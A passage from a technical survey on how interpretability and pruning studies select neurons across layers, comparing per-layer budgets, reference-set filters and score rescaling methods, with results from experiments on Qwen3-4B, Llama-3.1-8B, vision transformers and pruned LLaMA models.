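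The concern about scale is well supported because the alignment scores in a module add up to the length of its update. Coverage is a separate aim, and it assumes that every layer contains relevant neurons. Even if a layer does nothing specific to Python, a full quota of its neurons is still labeled "Python neurons".

A high score on Python tasks may also belong to a neuron that contributes to text of every kind. Wang and colleagues remove such neurons with a reference-set filter, which works separately in each layer and module:

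1. Rank the neurons on the target task.
2. Rank the same neurons on general text, by default the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-2, and mark the top scorers for exclusion.
3. Go down the target ranking, skip the marked neurons and stop when the quota is full.

Suppose a layer has a quota of three, its target ranking begins A, B, C, D, E, and neurons B, D and G are marked for exclusion. The filter selects A, C and E. Deleting the marked neurons from the top three without replacing them would leave only A and C, so layers with more overlap would have smaller budgets. Replacing them with the next unmarked neurons keeps the budgets equal, but the selection then includes lower-ranked neurons. The target ranking and the ranking used for exclusion are both computed within each layer, so applying any strictly increasing function to a layer's scores doesn't change the selection.

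The choice of general text seems to matter little. When Wang and colleagues replaced WikiText-2 with 10,000 web documents from the FineWeb collection, accuracy after suppression changed by at most 3.03 percentage points on any of six benchmarks. The number of target examples matters more. When they chose the top 1% of MLP neurons using 10 of the 378 Python tasks in MBPP+, the average Jaccard similarity per layer with the top 1% chosen from all 378 was 0.58. It rose to 0.82 with 100 tasks and 0.89 with 200.

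### Five neurons per layer in Qwen3-4B

The main experiment on code used no filter. Wang and colleagues scored neurons on MBPP+, zeroed the five highest-scoring ones in every layer of one module type (180 in total) and tested the model on Python, mathematics and general questions. They gave every scoring method the same budget.

To measure selectivity, they divided the average relative drop on the two Python benchmarks by the average relative drop on the other four plus 0.01. Their specificity index is the natural logarithm of this ratio, or zero if the logarithm is negative. The table leaves out AMC (competition mathematics) and GPQA (expert-level science), two of the other four benchmarks. All values except the index are accuracies in percent.

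| Module and score | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 83.54 | 82.28 | 94.40 | 81.37 | – |
| MLP, RACE | 0.00 | 74.34 | 92.80 | 81.79 | 2.91 |
| MLP, plain average of alignment | 0.00 | 75.13 | 89.86 | 81.33 | 2.79 |
| MLP, mean activation | 3.66 | 81.75 | 93.42 | 81.18 | 2.22 |
| MLP, AttnLRP | 83.54 | 74.87 | 95.04 | 81.84 | 1.15 |
| MLP, gradient times activation | 5.49 | 10.32 | 1.80 | 15.25 | 0.04 |
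| Attention, AttnLRP | 43.90 | 47.09 | 90.25 | 76.79 | 2.00 |
| Attention, RACE | 45.73 | 55.03 | 89.00 | 78.91 | 1.62 |
| Attention, gradient times activation | 49.39 | 57.94 | 76.35 | 77.79 | 0.57 |

Suppressing the MLP neurons RACE selected cut the HumanEval+ score from 83.54% to zero, but MBPP+ fell only to 74.34% and the general benchmarks barely changed. The largest other drop was on AMC, from 87.31% to 82.83%. RACE's index of 2.91 is the highest of any method, but the plain average of the same alignment scores comes close, so the uncertainty penalty added little in this test.

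As with mean activation, the different results on the two Python benchmarks do not fit a general loss of programming skill. Perplexity also casts doubt on that explanation. On 100 samples from each dataset, suppressing neurons selected in the same way raised perplexity by 264% on MBPP+ and by 741% on WikiText-2. The model became much worse at predicting ordinary prose, even though its accuracy on general benchmarks held up.

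A sweep of budgets with the filter gives a clearer picture. The next table sets it beside the unfiltered result.

| MLP neurons zeroed in each layer | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.54 | 82.28 |
| 5, unfiltered | 0.00 | 74.34 |
| About 10 (0.10%), filtered | 82.93 | 75.93 |
| About 24 (0.25%), filtered | 75.61 | 64.29 |
| About 49 (0.50%), filtered | 40.24 | 59.26 |
| About 73 (0.75%), filtered | 23.17 | 33.86 |
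| About 97 (1.00%), filtered | 1.22 | 3.17 |

Ten filtered neurons per layer barely lowered the HumanEval+ score, so the five unfiltered neurons that reduced it to zero probably included some that matter for text in general, which the filter excludes. As the filtered budget grows, both benchmark scores fall gradually, and at 1% both are close to zero. The filtered results are better evidence for neurons with a role in Python than the unfiltered run's higher index.

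The filtered selection also did far less general damage, although it contained about 19 times as many neurons. Perplexity rose by 77% on MBPP+ and 2.8% on WikiText-2. The rise on WikiText-2 was small partly because the filter used that text to decide which neurons to exclude from the selection. On MATH-500, which neither ranking used, perplexity rose by 24%. The selection was therefore more specific to code, but still affected mathematics somewhat.

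Without the filter, Wang and colleagues found that the model's generated text deteriorated badly on every kind of task at budgets of ten or more neurons per layer, so they report results for five. Ten neurons are only about 0.1% of an MLP layer in Qwen3-4B, but the budget applies to every layer, so ten neurons change in each of 36 layers, one after another along the residual stream.

Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the use of Python comprehensions, which build a list or similar object in one compact expression and can always be replaced with a loop. They collected 1,000 statements containing comprehensions, scored the neurons on them, applied the filter and suppressed ten neurons per layer. The number of MBPP+ answers with at least one comprehension fell from 55 to 16. When they chose the ten neurons per layer using MBPP+ itself, the number fell only to 44.

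They interpret this as steering the model's style without breaking its code, but the evidence that the code still works is weak, because they report correctness only for answers that still used a comprehension. All five answers they print from the altered model are wrong. In one, the expression that should square every number in a list has lost its loop and reads only "[num**2]". Some of the decline in comprehensions may therefore come from damaged syntax.

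### Larger models and attention neurons

Wang and colleagues repeated the filtered experiment on OLMo-3.1-32B, a 64-layer model, and chose neurons using MATH-500 math problems. Both budgets are shares of each layer's neurons, and the values are accuracies in percent.

| RACE selection | MATH-500 | AMC | GPQA | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 86.40 | 79.85 | 48.60 | 84.70 |
| MLP, 1% | 56.80 | 14.18 | 39.83 | 82.72 |
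| MLP, 5% | 6.72 | 7.46 | 37.79 | 77.79 |
| Attention, 1% | 85.61 | 76.86 | 47.74 | 82.63 |
| Attention, 5% | 84.43 | 65.67 | 42.49 | 80.35 |

Suppressing the selected MLP neurons lowered mathematics scores much more than general-knowledge scores, although GPQA also lost nearly nine points at 1%. Mean activation did almost as well as RACE, with an index of 1.47 at 1% compared with RACE's 1.65. The comparison on this model includes neither AttnLRP nor gradient times activation. Suppressing attention neurons had little effect on MATH-500 at either budget, and RACE's index for attention was zero at both.

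One possible explanation is overlap between tasks. Wang and colleagues selected the top 1% of neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B for Python, for mathematics and for general text. They divided the number of neurons common to all three selections by the number in at least one. This ratio averaged 0.264 across layers for attention and 0.085 for MLPs.

These ratios understate how much the selections overlap, because the denominator counts every neuron that appears in any of the three. If three selections of equal size have a ratio of 0.264, between 35% and 52% of each one must belong to all three. For 0.085, the range is 12% to 22%. High-scoring attention neurons therefore often score high on any text, and the filter discards many of them.

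The unfiltered runs on Qwen3-4B support this explanation. When Wang and colleagues suppressed the five attention neurons per layer that RACE ranked highest for mathematics, accuracy on MATH-500 fell only from 94.40% to 94.20%. HumanEval+ fell from 83.54% to 51.83%, nearly as much as when they selected the neurons using Python tasks. This suggests that these attention neurons matter to the model, but not especially for the task used to identify them.

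At five neurons per layer, AttnLRP was more selective than RACE in attention. It also roughly halved scores on both Python benchmarks, which fits a loss of programming ability better than RACE's split MLP result does. This advantage disappeared at the larger filtered budget, where suppressing the 1% of attention neurons that AttnLRP selected reduced MBPP+ to zero and MMLU-Redux to 6.07%, so the model lost almost all of its general ability as well as its programming ability. Which scoring method looks best can therefore depend on the size of the budget, even when every method gets the same budget.

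Differences between attention and MLPs also depend on the budget. A 1% budget removes 41 attention neurons per layer in Qwen3-4B but 97 MLP neurons, so the weaker effect of attention could come partly from the smaller number. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues removed 50 filtered neurons per layer from either module. Suppressing attention neurons lowered MATH-500 from 50.40% to 27.00%, while suppressing MLP neurons lowered it to 8.80%. MLP neurons therefore had the larger effect per neuron in this model, even though 50 neurons are only 0.35% of an MLP layer, compared with 1.2% of an attention layer.

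None of these experiments tests stratification, because all methods share the same budgets. The appendices do not test it either. Their budget sweep changes the quota but keeps it equal across layers, and their measures of overlap and stability compare selections within layers. A direct test would use the same CAM scores to select the same total, such as 180 MLP neurons, once from a single list of all layers' neurons and once with five per layer, and then compare the effects.

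### Neuron communities

Shilov and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire applied a per-layer budget to each prompt separately. They looked for communities, groups of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work together on many different texts. For each of about ten million prompts, they scored neurons by gradient times activation at the last token and kept the top five in each of layers 0 to 29, for a total of 150 neurons per prompt.

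Shilov and colleagues then built a graph that links two neurons if both were selected for at least five of the same prompts and this count is at least eight standard deviations above what their individual frequencies would predict. They used a clustering algorithm to divide the graph into candidate communities, which they tested by ablation on new prompts.

The budget determines which neurons can enter the graph. A neuron that never reaches the top five in its layer can't join a community, even if it outscores neurons in other layers. Every layer included has five candidates on every prompt, so no layer can crowd out another.

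Shilov and colleagues gave every layer the same budget except layers 30 and 31, the last two. They excluded these because importance there is spread over many neurons even for a single prompt, which made the search for communities noisier. The top five neurons in such a layer are a poor summary of what matters. Excluding the two layers amounts to setting their budgets to zero by hand after looking at the scores.

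They also removed 17 "always on" neurons, which appear in the top five for more than 20% of prompts. With five places for 14,336 neurons, the average neuron appears for about 0.035% of prompts, so each of these 17 appears more than 570 times as often. Removing them serves much the same purpose as RACE's filter, but the method doesn't refill the places they held. On many prompts, an always-on neuron therefore still takes one of its layer's five places, which leaves four for neurons with a more specific role.

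One of these communities includes the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an", one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 prompts ending in the article "an". They intervened only in those six layers, which have 86,016 MLP neurons in total, and kept the four always-on neurons there throughout.

| Intervention | Median KL divergence | Mean change in probability of the top word |
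|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all MLP neurons except the always-on four | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the always-on four | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The intact model gave its top word an average probability of 0.57. Removing the six neurons disrupted most predictions. Keeping those six while removing almost everything else in their layers had little effect. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

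The group also shows why coverage across depth can matter. In the tests described earlier, which removed members of this group, the mean divergence was 4.56 with none of the six neurons, 0.68 with only the layer 14 neuron, 0.07 with the layer 5 neuron added, and 0.06 with all six. Removing the layer 14 neuron from the full group barely changes the prediction, because the earlier neurons can take its place. A search that found only the strongest neuron would miss this backup, and the prediction would appear to depend mostly on one late neuron.

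A global list of 150 neurons per prompt might still have found the same group, since it could have included all six neurons. Shilov and colleagues did not test a global list. They compare eight scores using the top five neurons per layer for all of them, and their shuffled baseline swaps neurons between communities only within the same layer. Derogar Odolou and colleagues similarly match layers when they test their whole-model ranking against random neurons.

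Every included layer supplies the same number of candidate neurons, so the distribution of the resulting communities across depth is easier to interpret than one drawn from a global list. Neurons in communities that complete a split word are most common in layer 0. Those in retrieval and computation communities peak around layers 17 to 22, and those in communities that promote or suppress one word are concentrated in the last layers. Unequal numbers of candidates can't explain these differences, though the clustering and the ablation tests could still favour some depths. A language model assigned the community labels, and Shilov and colleagues warn that they may be inaccurate.

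Communities often span several layers. On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one community could account for the MLP contribution of at least one layer, compared with about 3% for shuffled communities. On 8.7% of prompts, a single community accounted for at least four layers together, and on 3.3% one accounted for at least twelve.

Five places can be too few when one layer has many relevant neurons. Feucht and colleagues had already identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that take part in addition. A single prompt can add at most five of them to the graph, so the search has to assemble such a group from many prompts. To check the score, Shilov and colleagues took the 40 neurons in that layer with the highest average score over 256 prompts. These included 17 of the 28 addition neurons and 14 of the 15 neurons known to take part in questions about weekdays. The score can therefore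 find many of these neurons when the budget is large enough.

### Neuron paths in vision transformers

A related design takes one neuron from each layer and scores the neurons jointly. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind RACE) studies image classifiers that process patches of a picture much as language models process tokens. In this paper, a neuron path is a set of MLP neurons, one from each layer.

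Yifan Wang and colleagues adopted this design after comparing two 12-layer models with almost identical architectures, ViT-B-16 and MAE-B-16. ViT-B-16 first learned from labels and MAE-B-16 by filling in hidden parts of pictures, then both went through final training on the same labelled images. For each image, the researchers selected the five neurons with the highest individual scores by integrated gradients. The selected neurons were spread across the layers in nearly opposite ways in the two models. Vision models build up from simple patterns to whole objects, so the group argues that every layer should have at least one significant neuron, which a ranking of individual neurons may miss.

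Their algorithm starts at the first layer and works upward. In each layer it tries every neuron together with those already on the path, and keeps the one that gives the highest joint score. If F is the probability of the correct label and a₁ to a_N are the activations of the neurons chosen so far, the joint attribution score is

JAS = (Σₙ aₙ) · ∫₀¹ Σₗ ∂F(αa₁, …, αa_N)/∂aₗ dα

The integral adds up the output's gradients as all the chosen neurons rise together from zero to their actual activations. Ordinary integrated gradients would multiply each activation only by its own gradient, so the total would equal the effect of removing the whole set. The published formula multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the gradients, so its score can differ from that effect. For example, if F = a₁ and the activations are 1 and 3, removing both neurons lowers the output by 1, but the joint score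 is 4.

The algorithm compares candidates only within a layer, as stratified selection does, but its choices in each layer depend on the neurons already chosen in earlier layers. Changing the scale in an early layer could therefore alter later choices, so the guarantee for separate rankings does not apply.

Yifan Wang and colleagues compared their paths with two other ways of choosing one neuron per layer. One takes the most active neuron, and the other, Influence Pattern, follows gradients from the input. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they set the 12 selected neurons to zero for each image. Each model has 36,864 MLP neurons.

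| Selection rule | ViT-B-16 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Most active neuron | +0.07 | −2.80 |
| Influence Pattern | −0.50 | −15.67 |
| Neuron path | −2.40 | −26.50 |

Doubling the path neurons instead raised accuracy by 2.04 points in ViT-B-16 and 7.28 points in MAE-B-16. The score uses each image's correct label to choose the neurons, so these gains do not mean the models could classify new images better.

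All three rules select one neuron per layer, so comparing them again tests the score, not the budget. Yifan Wang and colleagues varied the number of layers in a pruning experiment, keeping five neurons per layer for each image class and masking all other MLP neurons. Accuracy was 52.1% when they selected neurons from 6 layers, 52.7% with 9 and 54.1% with 12. This two-point gain weakly supports selecting neurons from every layer. Selecting neurons by activation improved accuracy almost as much, from 51.8% to 53.2%.

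## Rescaling scores so that layers can be ranked together

Equal budgets remove the effect of layer scale, but they also make every layer contribute the same share. The main alternative is rescaling, which adjusts the scores within each layer and module to a common scale before all neurons are ranked in one list. Layers can then still contribute different numbers of neurons.

The table gives four common adjustments, where s is a neuron's score and all sums, means and maximums are calculated within that neuron's layer. The last three columns show the results for the invented three-layer network, where the three highest raw scores were all in layer 3.

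| Divide by | Rescaled score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | s / √(Σs²) | 0.83, 0.50, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.85, 0.43, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.71, 0.47, 0.47, 0.24 |
| Standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | (s − mean) / SD | 1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Total | s / Σs | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.38, 0.25, 0.25, 0.13 |
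| Maximum | s / max | 1, 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 |

With the L2 norm, the top three scores are 0.85, 0.83 and 0.71, and they belong to the best possible choice of three neurons, one from each layer. The other adjustments give the same top three. Dividing by the maximum puts a layer 3 neuron with a true effect of 2 in fourth place, while the other adjustments correctly put the layer 1 neuron with a true effect of 3 there.

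None of these adjustments changes the order within a layer, because each rescales all of the layer's scores in the same way. The ranking therefore still selects the top few neurons in each layer, as a budget does, but the number selected now depends on how each layer's scores are distributed.

All four adjustments also cancel an unknown multiplier shared by every score in a layer. If each score is c times the true effect t, dividing by the L2 norm gives t / √(Σt²). But this also removes the true size of the layer's effects, so the rescaled scores are comparable across layers only if the true effects have about the same norm in each, as they do here (6, 4.7 and 4.2). If the raw scores had been correct, rescaling would have led to the same poor choice as equal budgets.

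### Dividing by the layer's norm

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues described this problem early, in a 2016 paper on image classifiers, *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They observed that the scale of some raw scores varies with depth, so without a correction someone would have to tune a multiplier for each layer by hand. They proposed dividing each layer's scores by their L2 norm instead.

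To test this, they removed each of the 4,224 feature maps (the image counterparts of neurons) in VGG-16, a classifier they had fine-tuned to recognise birds, and recorded the absolute change in loss. The table gives the Spearman correlation between several scores and these ablation results, with all layers ranked together. Min-max scaling sets the lowest score in each layer to 0 and the highest to 1.

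| Score | Raw | Divided by total | Divided by L2 norm | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Mean activation | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Optimal Brain Damage (uses second derivatives) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Gradient times activation gained the most from L2 scaling. Its correlation within single layers already averaged 0.73, so after scaling it could rank feature maps across layers too. Its correlation across layers rose in all five combinations of network and dataset that Molchanov and colleagues tested, from a range of 0.02–0.37 to 0.55–0.78.

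L2 scaling lowered the correlation for weight magnitude in all five. Differences in weight magnitude between layers apparently carried some information about importance, which rescaling removed. Median importance, as measured by ablation, tended to fall in deeper layers.

Part of the gain for gradient times activation may come from the group's choice to average the score over all positions in a feature map, whereas removing the map removes every position. Early maps in VGG-16 have 224 × 224 positions and the last ones have 14 × 14, which is 256 times fewer, so averaging shrinks early scores much more than late ones. L2 scaling corrects this. Rescaling might help less in a language model, because its layers all process the same number of tokens.

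In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) applied L2 scaling to transformers. They scored attention heads with a gradient method, divided each score by its layer's norm as the earlier paper recommended, and removed the lowest-scoring heads across the network in steps of 10%. They could remove about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in BERT without noticeable harm. They did not compare this with a ranking by raw scores.

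Their translation model also shows how much layers can differ. Most attention layers worked about as well with only their best head. But in the last layer that connects the output text to the input text, keeping only one head lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 36.1 to 22.5. L2 scaling gives such a layer's scores the same norm as those of every other layer.

After L2 scaling, layers still differ in how concentrated their scores are. In a layer of 10,000 neurons with equal scores, each scaled score is 0.01, while a neuron that dominates its layer has a scaled score of almost 1. The highest-ranked neurons therefore come from layers with a few dominant neurons. Scaled scores also depend on the number of neurons in each module. If scores were equal within each module, an attention neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would score 1.9 times as high as an MLP neuron, because its norm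 is computed over fewer neurons.

Squaring the scores before scaling them can change the final ranking, even though it does not change the raw ranking of positive scores. In the three-layer network, the second neuron of layer 1 ranks fourth after L2 scaling, with a score of 0.50 against 0.47 for the highest-scoring remaining neuron in layer 3. If the researcher squares the scores first, these values become 0.34 and 0.37, and the layer 3 neuron ranks fourth instead.

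*GLASS* (Sattarifard, Lavasani and colleagues, 2025), a method for skipping MLP neurons to speed up a model, uses a variant that divides a layer's activations at each token by their L2 norm before averaging them across tokens. This can reorder neurons within a layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations of 0 and 3 at one token and 40 and 30 at another. The first neuron has the higher plain average (20 against 16.5), but the second has the higher average after scaling (0.8 against 0.4), because the token with large activations no longer dominates.

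### Standardising by mean and spread

*Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes FLAP, a pruning method that uses standardisation. A neuron's score is the variance of its activation times the squared length of its output vector. FLAP replaces a removed neuron's activation with its average value, so removing a neuron whose activation hardly varies does little harm.

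Average scores differed greatly between layers and modules. An and colleagues warn that treating them all alike can badly damage the model, so they standardise the scores within each layer and module to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then apply one threshold to the whole network.

Layers with the same mean and spread can still have very different tails. Suppose the threshold is 3 standard deviations above the mean. A layer with normally distributed scores has 0.13% of its neurons above the threshold. A layer with exponentially distributed scores, which have a longer upper tail, has 1.8%, nearly 14 times as many. A layer with uniformly distributed scores has none, because its highest score is only about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. No layer can have more than 10% of its neurons above this threshold, whatever the distribution of its scores.

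Standardisation also doesn't account for differences in unit size. FLAP standardises individual attention channels and then combines the 128 channels of each head. Removing a head deletes far more weights than removing an MLP neuron, so An and colleagues apply an extra factor, such as 512/3. This matches the ratio of weights in LLaMA-7B, where a head uses 128 rows or columns in each of four matrices and an MLP neuron uses one in each of three.

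*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026), a study of social bias, applies the same adjustment to attention heads, standardising scores within each layer because the residual stream grows with depth. Alam warns that standardising over the whole network "ranks layers, not heads". Using a single mean and standard deviation for all heads would leave the raw global order unchanged.

Standardised scores can still have a depth trend. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Alam found that heads more active in biased answers than in unbiased ones centred on layer 11.7, whereas heads spread evenly across the layers would centre on 13.5. A different version of the score showed no clear trend in this model. Alam did not compare standardised scores with raw ones, and removing the selected heads did not reduce biased answers.

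The maximum possible standardised score is lower in a smaller group. Among n scores, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, which is 5.2 for the 28 heads in a Qwen layer and about 120 for the 14,336 neurons in a Llama-3.1-8B MLP. A single ranking of standardised head and neuron scores could therefore have only neurons at the top.

### Dividing by the total or the maximum

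Dividing each score by its layer's total turns it into a share of that layer. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) gives this formula for attention heads and describes it as robust to differences in layer scale. It also lists a version that divides by the total for the whole network. That version keeps the raw ranking because the divisor is the same for every score.

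For RACE's alignment scores, each share is the fraction of the module's update that one neuron supplies. Other scores with mixed signs can add up to almost zero, which would inflate the shares, or to a negative number, which would reverse their order. Researchers usually avoid this by taking absolute values first.

When the scores in each module add up to the same total, wide modules have lower average scores, which is why the gradient-based pruning methods described earlier emptied the layers with the most weights. This problem doesn't arise within one module type, where all layers have the same width.

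Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, divided by the maximum instead. They scored MLP neurons in the first, middle and last layers of five models by integrated gradients, and kept those above 80% of their layer's highest score. They pooled the neurons selected on different yes-or-no reading questions from BoolQ, counting each neuron once.

| Model (16-bit) | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
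|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 57 | 868 | 41 |
| Llama-2-7B | 66 | 1,198 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 513 | 936 | 38 |
| Qwen-3B | 960 | 3,708 | 25 |
| Qwen-7B | 816 | 3,261 | 34 |

Every layer's maximum score is 1 after this adjustment, but the counts differ by a factor of up to 148 within one model. A middle layer may have more neurons close to its maximum on each question, or different neurons may score highest on different questions. The pooled counts can't distinguish these explanations.

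### Very large scores

A single extreme score can change the rescaled scores of an entire layer. Such scores are a realistic concern because language models above roughly 6 billion parameters develop some channels with abnormally large values, as An and colleagues note from earlier work.

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons whose scores have a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1 and a maximum of 10. The table shows the effect on a neuron with a raw score of 8 when the highest score rises to 1,000 and all other raw scores stay the same.

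| Adjustment | Rescaled score before | Rescaled score after |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 7.0 | 0.69 |
| L2 norm | 0.057 | 0.0079 |
| Total | 0.00080 | 0.00073 |
| Percentile rank | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The outlier reduces the neuron's score a hundredfold when scores are divided by the maximum, about sevenfold when they are divided by the L2 norm, and by only 9% when they are divided by the total. Under standardisation, the neuron falls from 7 standard deviations above the mean to less than 1, mainly because the outlier raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 10, while the mean rises only from 1 to 1.1.

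In a global list, the outlier would rank near the top, but the selection could leave out the rest of its layer. Researchers can limit this by replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and interquartile range, which a single extreme score barely affects.

### Percentile ranks

A percentile rank uses only a neuron's position in its layer. If a layer has N neurons and r is a neuron's rank counted from the bottom, its percentile is

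p = r / N

In a layer of N neurons, the lowest-scoring neuron receives 1/N and the highest-scoring receives 1. Every layer then has the same evenly spaced scores, so the scale, outliers and shape of the original distribution have no effect.

This also removes the flexibility of a global ranking. A cutoff of p > 0.99 selects the top 1% of every layer, up to rounding. Applying a global cutoff to percentile ranks is therefore a stratified selection with the same percentage budget for every layer.

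Ties between layers can make the number of neurons selected from each layer slightly unequal. In a model with 36 equally wide layers, a list of 180 neurons contains exactly five from each. A list of 200 contains five from each plus 20 chosen from the 36 neurons that rank sixth in their layers. Ties within a layer can have a larger effect. If 90% of a layer's scores are zero and share an average percentile of about 0.45, a cutoff of 0.80 selects only the remaining 10% instead of 20%.

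Combining percentile ranks breaks the equivalence. In their refusal experiments, Eswar and colleagues gave each row a harmful-minus-harmless score, subtracted a penalty if the row was important to general language, and took the highest-scoring rows from the whole network. Each set of percentiles is evenly spread within every layer, but the differences between the sets may not be.

In an example with two layers of four rows each and no penalty, the rows in both layers have percentiles of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on harmful prompts. In layer A, each row has the same percentile on harmless prompts, so every difference is zero. In layer B, the order reverses on harmless prompts, so the differences are 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. Both rows in a global top two therefore come from layer B.

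In a large layer, the share of rows with a difference above 0.8 is zero if the two rankings are identical, 2% if they are unrelated and 10% if they are opposite. A layer contributes more rows when their ranking changes more with the type of prompt. The ranking may change because some rows matter specifically for harmful prompts, or because of noise.

The differences also show how similar the two rankings were. If the rankings were unrelated, 25% of rows would differ by more than 0.5 in either direction. For relevance propagation and integrated gradients on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Eswar and colleagues report that only 1.9% to 8.5% did, depending on the type of harm. For mean activation, at most 0.01% did, so its ranking hardly depended on whether the prompts were harmful.

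Sattarifard and colleagues also combine ranks, averaging a neuron's rank on the user's prompt with its rank on text that the model generated from an empty prompt. But they keep the same number of neurons in every layer, so it doesn't matter that the averages are distributed differently from layer to layer.

### Tests of rescaling in pruning and neuron studies

Few studies compare rescaled scores with raw ones. Shilov and colleagues tried standardising activations before multiplying them by the gradient. Their search for neuron communities then succeeded on 9.04% of prompts, compared with 9.94% without standardisation. They took the top five neurons per layer in both cases, so this result doesn't show whether standardisation makes scores comparable across layers.

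*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) studies attention heads that do almost nothing. One measure it uses to score heads is the length of their output at the last token. Dividing this length by a value from other heads in the same layer always worked better than dividing it by a value from the same head. This supports using the layer as the reference group, but it doesn't compare either method with raw scores.

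*Layer-compensated Pruning for Resource-constrained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared a corrected global ranking of filters in image classifiers with a raw global ranking and with pruning every layer equally. It learned the corrections from training data instead of calculating them from each layer's scores. Before any retraining, networks pruned with the corrected ranking were more accurate than those pruned with either alternative. The raw ranking removed filters from shallow layers first, which worked well for reducing computation, because those layers use the most, but less well for reducing model size.

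For language models, An and colleagues compared standardised global ranking with equal budgets by removing half of LLaMA-7B under each, using the same FLAP score. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 12.6 to 31.8 with the standardised ranking and to 57.6 when every layer and module lost the same share. Unequal allocation was clearly better here, but the experiment didn't include a global ranking of raw scores, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from standardising them.

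## Equal or unequal budgets: what is lost and what comparisons show

An equal budget removes the effect of unknown layer scales by ignoring all score differences between layers, including those that reflect what the neurons do. A second invented network shows how much harm this can do. It has three layers of four neurons, and effects add up as before, but this time the scores are correct.

| Layer | True effects |
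|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 9, 8, 7, 1 |

One neuron per layer captures a total effect of 11. The best three neurons are all in layer 3 and capture 24.

The loss from equal budgets shrinks as the selection grows. Two neurons per layer capture 21 of a possible 27, and three per layer capture 30, the most that nine neurons can capture. Equal budgets lose nothing in this network once the quota covers all the strong neurons in layer 3. Quotas in neuron studies are often too small for that. For example, layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B has 28 addition neurons, but the budget is five per prompt.

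### The equal-effect rule

Let eₗ(k) be the effect of the k-th most important neuron in layer l, and Kₗ the number of neurons taken from that layer. The best budgets maximise

Σₗ [eₗ(1) + eₗ(2) + … + eₗ(Kₗ)]

for a fixed total number of neurons. Suppose the last neuron taken in one layer has an effect of 2, while the best neuron left out of another has an effect of 5. Swapping them keeps the total number the same and adds 3. The budgets are optimal when no such swap helps.

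In a layer with thousands of neurons, effects usually change little from one rank to the next. The rule is then to select neurons until the last one taken in each layer has the same causal effect across layers. A layer whose best neuron falls below that level gets no places. In the second network, the cutoff for selecting three neurons lies between effects of 7 and 1, so layers 1 and 2 get no places.

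A global ranking by true effect would follow this rule automatically, but a ranking by raw score may not. If scores in layer l are cₗ times the true effects, a score cutoff of t corresponds to an effect cutoff of t/cₗ in that layer. In the first invented network, with multipliers of 1, 2 and 8, a score cutoff of 8 corresponds to effect cutoffs of 8, 4 and 1. The order within a layer shows which neuron comes next, but not how large its effect is compared with that of the next neuron in another layer. That comparison requires the ratios between the multipliers, which cannot be determined from the scores alone.

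Rescaling replaces the missing ratios between layers with the assumption that every layer has the same total effect. In the second network, dividing by each layer's total gives the top three neurons scores of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.28 and every neuron in layers 1 and 2 a score of 0.25, so the ranking still selects the best three. But if the effects in layer 1 were 10, 10, 10 and 10, its rescaled scores would still be 0.25. The ranking would select the same three neurons, with a total effect of 24, although three from layer 1 would have a total effect of 30.

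The equal-effect rule also assumes that effects add up, and in real models they may not. *EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from Llama-3-8B. Removing one set of attention and MLP modules raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.54 to 188.01, but removing the same modules plus some others raised it only to 24.39. When units interact this strongly, the value of selecting another neuron from one layer depends on which neurons have already been selected from the other layers.

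### Global and equal selection for predicting false answers

The most direct comparison of selection rules for neurons comes from Derogar Odolou and colleagues, who used MLP neurons to predict false answers. They trained linear classifiers on neurons chosen by three rules:

- The global rule takes the highest-scoring neurons from any layer, up to 1% of all the MLP neurons in the model.
- The layer-balanced rule takes the same total but divides it evenly among the layers.
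- The fixed rule takes the top 1% of each layer.

They repeated the comparison at different depth cutoffs, letting each rule choose only from layers up to the cutoff. With every layer available, the layer-balanced and fixed rules select the same neurons. With half the layers available, the layer-balanced rule takes 2% of each, and the fixed rule selects only half as many neurons.

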